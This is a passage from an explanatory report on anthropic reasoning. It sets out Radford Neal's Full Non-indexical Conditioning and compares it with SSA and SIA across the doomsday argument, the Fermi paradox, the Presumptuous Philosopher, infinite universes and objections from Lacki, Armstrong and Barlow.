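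In one of Neal's examples, you are sure that there will never be more than 10¹² humans, but you think Jupiter may have intelligent inhabitants, and that there will be 10¹⁶ of them if there are any. Under SSA, you should divide the odds that they exist by about 10,000, because if they did exist, you would probably have been one of them. Cosmologists have met this problem too. *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology* (2017) uses a similar example about Jovians, from the physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki, to introduce what it describes as a widely shared worry about assuming that we are typical observers.

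A determined supporter of the doomsday argument can accept all of these conclusions, since they are consistent with one another and none shows a false step in the calculation. But they make SSA alone much harder to believe.

### What your birth rank tells you under FNC

According to Neal, the mistake is to treat your rank as the result of a draw from all the humans who will ever live. Under FNC, you ask instead how probable it is that someone exists with your memories, which include your knowledge of your rank. Only the human with rank r could be that person. Let e be the tiny probability that the human with rank r has all your other memories. If N is less than r, no such human exists and the probability is zero. If N is r or more, the probability is e, and it makes no difference how many people are born afterwards. The e's cancel, which leaves

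P(N = n, given your memories) = P(N = n) / P(N ≥ r)

for every n of at least r, and zero for every smaller n. So you cut off the part of the prior that lies below your own rank and rescale the rest. In the example, both totals are greater than 6 × 10¹⁰, so the probability of colonising the galaxy stays at 1/2.

This is like the numbered rooms case after you have seen the 2 on your door. In the coin-flip experiment, having more subjects made it more likely that someone with your memories would exist, because any of the subjects might have had them. But a longer future doesn't make this more likely, because the people in it will remember a different century.

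You can check the result by imagining a thousand planets, each with a species like ours. On 500 of them the species dies out after 10¹¹ births, and on the other 500 it lasts until 10¹⁴. Each planet has one individual with a birth rank of 6 × 10¹⁰, and half of these individuals belong to species with a long future. If they all guess that the total will be no more than ten times their rank, half of them will be wrong. The same guess is right for nine-tenths of all the people on each planet, but on the long-lived planets the people who get it right are born much later than you.

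SSA alone gives 1/2 in this case too, if the reference class contains the people on all thousand planets. You are more likely to belong to a populous species, which cancels the effect of your low rank. But the doomsday effect returns if you don't know whether intelligent species in general die young. Suppose either all thousand species end after 10¹¹ individuals or all of them reach 10¹⁴. SSA again favours the short lives by 1,000 to 1. FNC doesn't change the odds, because a thousand individuals have your rank either way.

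The physicist Ken Olum thought an intelligent species had a fair chance of colonising its galaxy and reaching a population of perhaps 10¹⁹, in which case most observers should belong to a galactic civilisation. We don't, and Olum regarded this as a conflict between SSA and observation. Neal points out that this is essentially the doomsday argument, except that Olum was too confident of colonisation to accept its conclusion. Under FNC there is no conflict, as long as species are too rare to interfere with one another, because what a species does later doesn't affect whether it produces someone like you at our stage.

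*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) sets up the problem in much the same way. The evidence is that a person called Alice exists, and her birth rank is one of the details that make her Alice, so it doesn't count as a separate observation. She can do separate analyses for *Homo sapiens* and the whole genus *Homo* at the same time. Her rank is still slightly informative about the total, since the two numbers share a common scale.

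### Why Neal doesn't settle for SSA with SIA

Adding SIA to SSA also removes the doomsday effect. In the example, SIA favours the larger future by 1,000 to 1, and your rank then favours the smaller one by the same factor, so the two cancel.

Including apes or cyborgs in the reference class would make no difference, because the size of the class cancels, as it did in the rooms case. You are left with the prior, cut off below r, as under FNC. The same happens with any group if you know its size and know that you belong to it. In a world of n people, the Himalayan villager has a 100/n chance of being among the hundred people at the highest altitudes. SIA multiplies this by n, which gives 100 for every n, so the villager's altitude is no longer evidence about world population.

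Neal accepts these results but dislikes how SIA and SSA combine to reach them. His example is a theory that all bacteria are intelligent. There are about 10²¹ times as many bacteria as humans on Earth, so SIA multiplies the odds in favour of the theory by 10²¹. SSA then divides them by 10²¹, because you would almost certainly have been a bacterium if the theory were true, and the two factors cancel. With SSA alone you would keep only the division, and could rule out intelligent bacteria just by noticing that you aren't one. FNC needs neither adjustment. You are not a bacterium, so whether bacteria think makes no difference to the chance that someone has your memories.

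The choice between FNC and SSA+SIA is partly a matter of taste, since they agree wherever it is clear how to apply both. But FNC explains that the reference class cancels because it was never relevant. Neal also warns that his refutation of the doomsday argument depends on FNC being sound, and FNC shares with SIA a strong preference for populous universes.

### Lacki's objection

The astronomer Brian Lacki (2023), in *The Noonday argument*, rejects the doomsday argument for a different reason. The calculation penalises a theory in proportion to the number of distinguishable observers it predicts, and Lacki argues that anyone who reasons this way will become a solipsist, believing that no other conscious beings exist. Your chance of being this particular person is 1 if you are the only person, but 1 in 10¹¹ if there are 10¹¹ people. So you should end up believing solipsism unless you begin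 with odds of more than 10¹¹ to 1 against it.

A supporter of SSA could answer that the theory that only one person exists doesn't specify which person, and that its advantage disappears if you divide its prior probability among everyone who might have been the only one. This works against solipsism in general, but less well against the specific theory that only *you* exist, unless you can justify giving that theory a prior as small as one in a hundred billion.

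Lacki's own method, which he calls Fine Graining with Auxiliary Indexicals, draws partly on Neal's. Indexical facts help you work out where you are within a given world, but they can't directly count for or against a physical theory. Your birth rank is such a fact, and you could only have been born at the rank you have. Lacki accepts that the doomsday calculation can work for an outsider. If an alien historian picked one human at random from a complete list and got number 60 billion, the historian could reasonably infer that the list wasn't enormously longer. The argument is tempting because this situation closely resembles yours, but you didn't pick yourself from a list.

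### Pessimism from an empty sky

Neal does find some grounds for pessimism in the apparent absence of extraterrestrials. A species that spread at 1% of the speed of light could reach most of the galaxy in about 10 million years, a small fraction of the galaxy's age, yet we see no sign that any has been here. FNC seems to make this problem, known as the Fermi paradox, worse because it favours theories on which beings like you arise easily.

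But someone with your memories also has to be left alone. If another species had colonised the Earth long ago, humans would never have evolved, and if one had made contact, you would remember hearing about it. Neal therefore writes the probability that someone like you exists as

p exp(−fpV)

Here p is the probability that a person with your memories would arise if nobody interfered. You don't know its value, because it depends on unsettled questions about planets, the origin of life and the evolution of intelligence. The same unknowns determine how often intelligent species arise elsewhere, so the number of such species is also proportional to p. The factor f represents how likely these species are to interfere, which depends on how stable technological civilisations are, how easy interstellar travel is, and how often anyone wants to explore, colonise or communicate. V is the total opportunity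 for interference over all the places and times from which another species could have reached us by now. The expected number of interfering species is fpV, and if they act more or less independently, the chance that there are none is exp(−fpV).

When V is zero, a larger p always raises your chance of existing. When V is above zero, a larger p also means more neighbours who could interfere, and the formula reaches its maximum when fpV = 1. The expected number of interfering neighbours is then one, which leaves a probability of about 0.37 that none interferes, so it is not very surprising that we see no other civilizations.

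To see what this implies for us, Neal gives p and f broad priors, with 95% ranges spanning factors of about 100,000 and 1,000 respectively. He scales f so that V is the expected number of interfering species when p and f take their middle values. He then considers one factor within f that has a prior mean of 0.111, such as the probability that a technological civilisation avoids destroying itself. For comparison, he does the same for one factor within p, such as the probability that single-celled life gives rise to multicellular life.

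| V | Mean of the factor in f | Mean of the factor in p |
|---|---|---|
| Prior, before using FNC | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.137 |
| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.120 |
| 1 | 0.093 | 0.116 |
| 10 | 0.089 | 0.111 |

The more opportunity others have had to reach us, the more their absence suggests that something usually stops them, and it might stop us too. Neal finds this disturbing, but the estimate falls by only about a fifth even when V is 10, whereas Leslie's calculation divided the odds of a long future by a thousand. The exact figures depend on priors that Neal chose for illustration. We might also be glad to find that some of the factors in f are small, such as the chance that a species will decide to destroy another's habitat.

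The formula includes neither your birth rank nor the number of people still to be born. The pessimism comes from the observation that we know of no other intelligent species, and a different observation would change it. In a footnote, Neal invites readers who believe they have seen extraterrestrials to apply FNC themselves and reach a different conclusion.

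## Very large universes: where the rule is most disputed

FNC does not favour theories that predict a long human future, because people born in later centuries couldn't have your memories. People on distant planets might have had them, though, so a theory that puts more people in the universe makes it more probable that someone with your memories exists. FNC therefore favours such theories, as SIA does, and critics think this leads to absurd confidence about physics.

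### The Presumptuous Philosopher

In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković argue against SIA with a story set in the year 2100. Physicists have two theories left, equally good on ordinary grounds. Both predict a finite universe, but one predicts a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment that will rule out one of the theories. A presumptuous philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already shows that the theory with more observers is about a trillion times more probable.

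FNC gives the philosopher the same support, because having a trillion times as many observers makes it about a trillion times more probable that someone has your memories.

In a sequel, the philosopher bets on the more populous of two new theories, standing to win $1,000 or lose $10,000, and loses. The experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of being misleading, and the philosopher still gives the other theory only about one chance in a million and accepts the same bet on a repeat. Bostrom and Ćirković think this is plainly foolish. The lost bet proves little, because they chose the outcome, and such losses would almost never happen if the philosopher's odds were right. The philosopher's confidence about physics before any experiment is harder to accept.

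A supporter of SIA can answer that thirders are already committed to this. If Tails meant a trillion awakenings for Beauty instead of two, the reasoning that gave 1/3 would make her favour Tails by a trillion to one. Someone who accepts that reasoning in the small case but not the large one has to explain where it stops working. Accepting the philosopher's conclusion also allows a simple theory, whereas SSA alone leads back to reference classes and the doomsday argument. Similarly, some philosophers in population ethics accept that a vast number of barely worthwhile lives could be better than a small number of excellent ones, because they think the theories that avoid this have worse consequences.

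This defence works equally well for FNC as long as duplicates are improbable. It is weaker when applied to the laws of physics, because we don't know the chance of a given set of laws the way we know a fair coin's chance of landing Heads.

### More crowded universes

Neal thinks the story conflates two situations. A theory can predict more observers by predicting a more crowded universe or a bigger one, and he is much more willing to defend the philosopher when the universe is only more crowded.

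Neal's example is a theory Marochnik published in 1983, in which earth-like planets form only around stars that orbit the galaxy's centre at nearly the same rate as its spiral arms. These stars lie in a band that might contain between 1% and 10% of the galaxy. Suppose the figure is 5%, the only rival theory has earth-like planets forming everywhere, and nobody in one star system can detect anyone in another.

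If you find the theories equally plausible and don't know where the sun is, FNC favours the rival by 20 to 1, because the rival has twenty times as many planets on which someone like you might have arisen. If astronomers then discover that the sun is in the band, the odds return to even, because only someone living in the band is likely to remember such a discovery, and the band has the same number of planets on both theories. SSA alone starts at even odds and ends at 20 to 1 in favour of Marochnik.

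To decide between these answers, Neal imagines that a dozen intelligent patterns of plasma live in the atmosphere of every star. These beings can infer nothing about planets from their own existence. When those in our sun notice humans, they learn that this star has an earth-like planet, which had only a 1 in 20 chance if Marochnik is right. They therefore favour the rival theory by 20 to 1, then return to even odds when they learn where the sun is. FNC gives the same answers. Neal compares the last step to finding a certain fish in an acidic lake, which doesn't show whether the fish also lives in other lakes.

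SSA alone can bring humans and star-beings into agreement if they share a reference class, but then the odds on a theory about planets depend on how many star-beings there are:

| What everyone knows | FNC | SSA alone, a dozen star-beings per star | SSA alone, trillions per star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and star-beings both exist | 1 to 20 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 20 |
| The sun is also in the band | 1 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

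The entries are the odds for Marochnik's theory. A supporter of SSA could reply, as the halfer did about the Prince, that the star-beings, unlike humans, might have found no humans. The table is still awkward for SSA, because the number of plasma creatures has no obvious bearing on where planets form.

Applying FNC also means working out who might have had your memories. You have probably seen photographs of other galaxies, and those galaxies would look different from outside ours, so only planets in our galaxy count. If Marochnik's theory made an exception for our galaxy, FNC wouldn't count against it at all. Perhaps only one part of the galaxy could have produced a planet just like ours, but you don't know which part, and as with the digit of π, that is enough for FNC to work. Similarly, someone who knows little about architecture might study detailed photographs of a house without being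 able to tell whether it is in India or Canada.

A factor of 20 is easy to accept, but Neal admits that larger ones are more troubling. Suppose you calculate from Newton's theory of gravity that the galaxy has a thousand earth-like planets. You think there is about a 9% chance that Einstein's theory would give a different answer, and when you redo the calculation with his theory, you get a billion. You make mistakes in about a tenth of such calculations, so by ordinary reasoning the two answers are now roughly equally likely. Even before you check your arithmetic, FNC shifts the odds to a million to one in favour of the billion.

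Neal answers that real galaxies can't be arbitrarily crowded, since other species would then have interfered with us. Given that limit on the density of observers, the boost in probability from your existence is split between a large number of planets and other things that would make your existence more probable, such as life starting easily. This is reasonable for our own galaxy, but it doesn't help with Bostrom and Ćirković's sequel, in which the two theories differ a trillionfold in density but civilisations are too sparse on either for any to notice another. For that case, Neal can rely only on the star-beings.

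### Bigger universes

Now suppose both theories predict the same density of observers, but one predicts 10²⁴ galaxies and the other 10¹². FNC favours the larger universe by a trillion to one. Neal concedes that this seems unreasonable to most people. Appealing to companions doesn't help him here, because the larger universe would also contain more star-beings, and if they used FNC they would reach the same conclusion and find it just as strange.

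Olum, who defended SIA, proposed giving theories a lower prior probability in proportion to the size of the universe they predict. His analogy was a stranger who asks you for a dollar and promises to pay back ten tomorrow. You refuse, so you must think the chance that he will pay is below 1 in 10. You would also refuse if he promised ten million, so you must think the chance that he would pay that much is below 1 in 10 million. Bostrom and Ćirković reply that scientists prefer theories with fewer assumptions, not theories with less matter, and that cosmologists are not reluctant to believe in an enormous universe. They also point out that a discount for size makes no difference in their sequel, where both universes are equally large.

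Neal finds Olum's discount contrived, but thinks it raises the right question of where prior probabilities for such theories could come from. If you wonder where eels spawn, you can draw on what you know about other fish and ocean currents. That knowledge rests on instincts shaped by natural selection, which is some reason to trust them. But suppose the larger universe is flat and shaped like a doughnut (a torus), and the smaller one is curved like a sphere. Our evolution did not prepare us to judge which is more probable. It would be arbitrary to make the sphere a trillion times more probable in advance, and Neal thinks it would be just as arbitrary to make them equally probable.

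Someone who prefers the smaller universe could also add a trillion others like it, differing only in how chance events turned out. FNC would then favor neither option. The extra universes are inelegant, but Neal considers that a minor problem next to odds of a trillion to one.

Neal concludes that the story gives no clear reason to reject FNC. This seems fair, since the story depends on the two theories starting out equally probable. But his conclusion doesn't vindicate the philosopher, because if nobody can give these theories a sensible prior, FNC can't produce a sensible final probability.

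### Could anyone else have your memories?

So far this report has assumed a universe small enough that a second person with your memories is very improbable. Bostrom (2002), in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, explains what goes wrong if the universe is larger. Black holes emit radiation at random, and there is a tiny chance that one will emit any given object, including a human brain in the middle of any experience. If there are infinitely many black holes, all of these "freak observers" exist.

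Astronomers have measured the temperature of the cosmic background radiation, the afterglow of the Big Bang, at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. Suppose it is really 3.1. In a big enough universe, a brain formed by chance or an astronomer with a faulty instrument will still observe 2.7. The probability that *someone* observes 2.7 is therefore 1 whichever figure is right, so the measurement can't help us choose between them. Assuming that observations are accurate doesn't help, because chance will also produce small regions where the radiation really is at 2.7.

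In an infinite universe, theories can agree on what at least one observer sees but differ in what most observers see. Bostrom's remedy is the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which has us reason as if we were random observers, because a random observer is unlikely to be one of the few who are misled. According to *The Noonday Argument*, this is why people assume that we are typical observers at all.

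Neal thinks FNC can solve the problem without SSA. The problem is serious even without black holes. Fraud, noise and incompetence probably spoil at least one observation in a billion, and there may well be more than a billion inhabited planets in the part of the universe we can observe, so many astronomers have probably been misled. But you know more than the fact that someone got 2.7, because you also have all your other memories. Let e be the chance that someone exists with those other memories. If the true value is 2.7, the chance that such a person exists and also remembers that measurement is about e. If it is 3.1, the person must also have been misled, so the chance is about e divided by a billion. The odds are therefore a billion to one in favour of 2.7. Misled astronomers elsewhere don't change this, because their other memories differ from yours.

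This works only if e is small, so Neal estimates how big the universe would have to be to contain a duplicate of you. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons. If each stores one bit of information, there are 2 to the power 10¹¹ possible sets of memories, or about 10^(3 × 10¹⁰), a number with thirty billion digits. Differences in DNA add comparatively little, perhaps 10^180,000 distinguishable people. The observable universe has around 10²² stars. Even if every star had an inhabited planet, with 10¹⁰ people in each of 10¹⁰ generations, there would have been only 10⁴² observers. The universe would have to be 10^29,999,999,958 times larger than the part we can see for a duplicate to be likely.

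The estimate is rough, and it treats every pattern of bits as equally probable, which real memories surely aren't. But even if only one bit in a million were free to vary, there would be about 10^30,000 possibilities.

### When duplicates are common

FNC and SIA part company at this point. FNC uses the chance that at least one person has your memories, which can't exceed 1, while SSA with SIA uses the expected number of such people, which can grow forever. The difference shows up when you compare a universe with another that is ten times larger:

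| Expected number with your memories, smaller universe | Larger universe | Odds for the larger under SSA with SIA | Odds for the larger under FNC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 10 to 1 | 9.96 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 to 1 | 6.64 to 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 to 1 | 1.58 to 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 to 1 | 1.00 to 1 |

SIA favours an infinite universe infinitely strongly, while the preference for larger universes under FNC stops growing once somebody is practically certain to have your memories. But observations then stop counting as evidence under FNC. In an infinite universe, someone has all your memories, including the memory that the cosmic background radiation was measured at 2.7 kelvin, whatever its true temperature is. Conditioning on the fact that someone has these memories therefore doesn't change the probabilities of the possible temperatures, and the freak-observer problem returns.

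Neal himself acknowledges that very large universes are a problem for FNC. Tomasik and critics on LessWrong add that he can't avoid the problem by assuming the universe is smaller, because FNC favours large universes. By Neal's figures, a universe no larger than the part we can see has about one chance in 10^29,999,999,958 of containing someone with your memories, whereas an infinite one is certain to. Unless you began with even longer odds against an infinite universe, you will conclude under FNC that you live in one, and then you can learn nothing more from observation. To avoid this, you would in practice have to give infinite universes a prior probability of zero, but it is hard to justify ruling out a consistent theory just because it undermines your method.

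One LessWrong critic thinks FNC has a problem even in a modestly sized universe. If a civilisation filled its surroundings with observers and fooled many of them into thinking they lived on an isolated planet, someone like you would have many more chances to exist. Neal noted in a footnote that FNC might favour the idea that we live in a computer simulation or unknowingly belong to a galactic civilisation, but he did not pursue the point.

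### Neal's case for ignoring infinity

Neal's interim solution is to ignore infinite universes, as everyone does in daily life. He doubts that the difference between a vast universe and an infinite one could matter to questions about our own neighbourhood. Light from very distant regions hasn't reached us, so we have no contact with any duplicates there. Even an immortal who received news from ever further away would have to keep adding memories, which would make a duplicate rarer still. He also points out that infinity causes problems well beyond FNC, because if everything happens somewhere, it isn't clear why you should strive for a good outcome here.

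More generally, Neal warns that people who make a fantastic assumption often go on to use premises that the assumption has made false. The philosopher John Searle imagined someone in a room who knows no Chinese but produces Chinese answers by following a program's rules by hand, and concluded that a computer running the program wouldn't understand Chinese either. Neal thinks that the person and the room together do understand Chinese. He also thinks that anyone who could run the program in their head would have powers a billion times greater than ours, so our experience of ordinary people is no guide to what else that head might contain. In Newcomb's problem, you may take one or both of two boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other holds $1,000,000 only if a nearly infallible predictor foresaw that you would take it alone. Neal argues that such a predictor would have to simulate you, and that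 the simulation would be conscious if minds depend only on how a system functions. He concludes that you should take only the second box, because you might be the simulation.

These examples are a good reason to distrust intuitions about strange cases, but an infinite universe differs from them because we might live in one. Bostrom and Ćirković say that most cosmologists probably believe we do. Neal accepts this difference and admits that infinity may prove unavoidable. As with the Sleeping Beauty problem, he expects a better version of FNC to leave the answers to local questions unchanged.

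As a partial repair, Tomasik suggests treating yourself as equally likely to be any of the observers you can't distinguish from yourself. If some universes have radiation at 2.7 degrees and others at 3.1, most people with your memories are in the 2.7 ones, so you probably are too. You can then infer where you are within a given collection of universes, but not which collection exists. You could instead change how you make decisions and leave your beliefs alone. If you count the payoff to every duplicate who makes the same choice, a theory carries more weight when its truth would put more people in your position, and you act as if you had learned from the measurement. The total number of duplicates then cancels out. But it would be odd if the force of evidence depended on how much you cared about your duplicates.

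Because Neal treats the universe as finite, he can assess an argument from string theory. The theory may permit 10⁵⁰⁰ or more sets of physical laws, and the physicist Leonard Susskind uses this "landscape" to explain why our laws suit life so well. If universes of every kind exist, he argues, we are bound to find ourselves in a habitable one. Suppose 10¹⁰ of the sets allow intelligent life and 10⁶ of those also fit everything you remember. Compare the landscape with an equally plausible theory that has just as many universes but only one set of laws, which is known and fits your memories. Under SSA alone the odds for the landscape are 10⁻⁴, because lifeless universes don't count against it, but under FNC they are 10⁻⁴⁹⁴. Neal concludes that the suitability of our laws for life is no argument for the landscape, though he allows that the landscape may exist.

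### Identical copies and random bits

Stuart Armstrong's objection, in *Anthropics*, needs no infinite universe. Suppose there is either one copy of you or N identical copies, with equal probability, and the copies never communicate. Since someone has your experience either way, FNC leaves the odds at 1 to 1. Each copy then sees k random bits. The chance that some copy sees exactly your sequence is 2^(−k) if there is one copy and 1 − (1 − 2^(−k))^N if there are N. Dividing the larger by the smaller gives the odds for N copies, which for N = 10 are:

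| Random bits seen | Odds for ten copies | Probability of ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 to 1 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 2.00 to 1 | 0.666 |
| 2 | 3.77 to 1 | 0.791 |
| 3 | 5.90 to 1 | 0.855 |
| 5 | 8.70 to 1 | 0.897 |
| 10 | 9.96 to 1 | 0.909 |

With N = 2 this is Van Horn's formula for Beauty. The problem is that every sequence of bits has the same effect, so you know before the first bit arrives that you will soon favour ten copies by nearly 10 to 1, yet you aren't supposed to favour them now. If the copies then forget everything but the last bit, the odds drop back to about 2 to 1.

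A commenter replied that this is just the Sleeping Beauty problem again, and that the question may differ slightly before and after the bits arrive. But nobody loses a memory or gets copied between the two moments, so the only change seems to be some irrelevant digits.

The objection has little practical force for observers who already differ. Neal estimates that you have about 10¹¹ bits of memory, which puts you so far down the table that more bits would not noticeably change the odds. Ordinary people using FNC therefore won't find their beliefs drifting predictably. But the objection does count against FNC as a fundamental rule. SIA gives odds of 10 to 1 from the start, whereas FNC treats the ten minds as evidence only once trivial differences appear between them, and it is hard to see why those differences should matter.

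Barlow (2025), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, arrives at the same boundary mathematically. Barlow imagines identical people in sealed rooms, with a random event determining which rooms are occupied. An outsider can telephone a room. Barlow assumes that people who know only that they exist should think themselves equally likely to be in any occupied room, and that a person who gets a call should agree with the caller about the random event once they have shared what they know, much as Neal expects companions to agree. Given some technical conditions, these assumptions allow only one answer, which is to weight each outcome by the number of people it produces. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, this gives heads a probability of 1/3.

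Barlow then lets each person see a colour. If no two people can see the same colour, conditioning on "someone sees this colour" gives the same result as conditioning on "I see it". Barlow doesn't discuss FNC, but Neal's rule is safe in exactly this situation. If two people can see the same colour, "someone sees it" is weaker than what you have learned, and conditioning on it can give badly wrong answers.

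Barlow's example comes from Hartle and Srednicki. The universe goes through 1,000 cycles, and either all of them are red or only one is, with equal probability. Observers almost certainly exist in every cycle, and you see red. The probability that only one cycle is red should then be 1/1001, but conditioning on "someone sees red" leaves the odds about even, because that is practically certain on both theories. An ordinary person using FNC would also get 1/1001, since a thousand red cycles give a thousand chances for someone with that person's memories to see red. Identical observers with no other memories would get 1/2.

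Counting observers, as Barlow does, avoids both this mistake and Armstrong's drift, but it brings back the Presumptuous Philosopher problem in full. Barlow acknowledges that the thirder's method, with some plausible extensions, would make you certain that the universe is infinite before you observed anything. Barlow still considers the halfer's difficulties more immediate and more fundamental.
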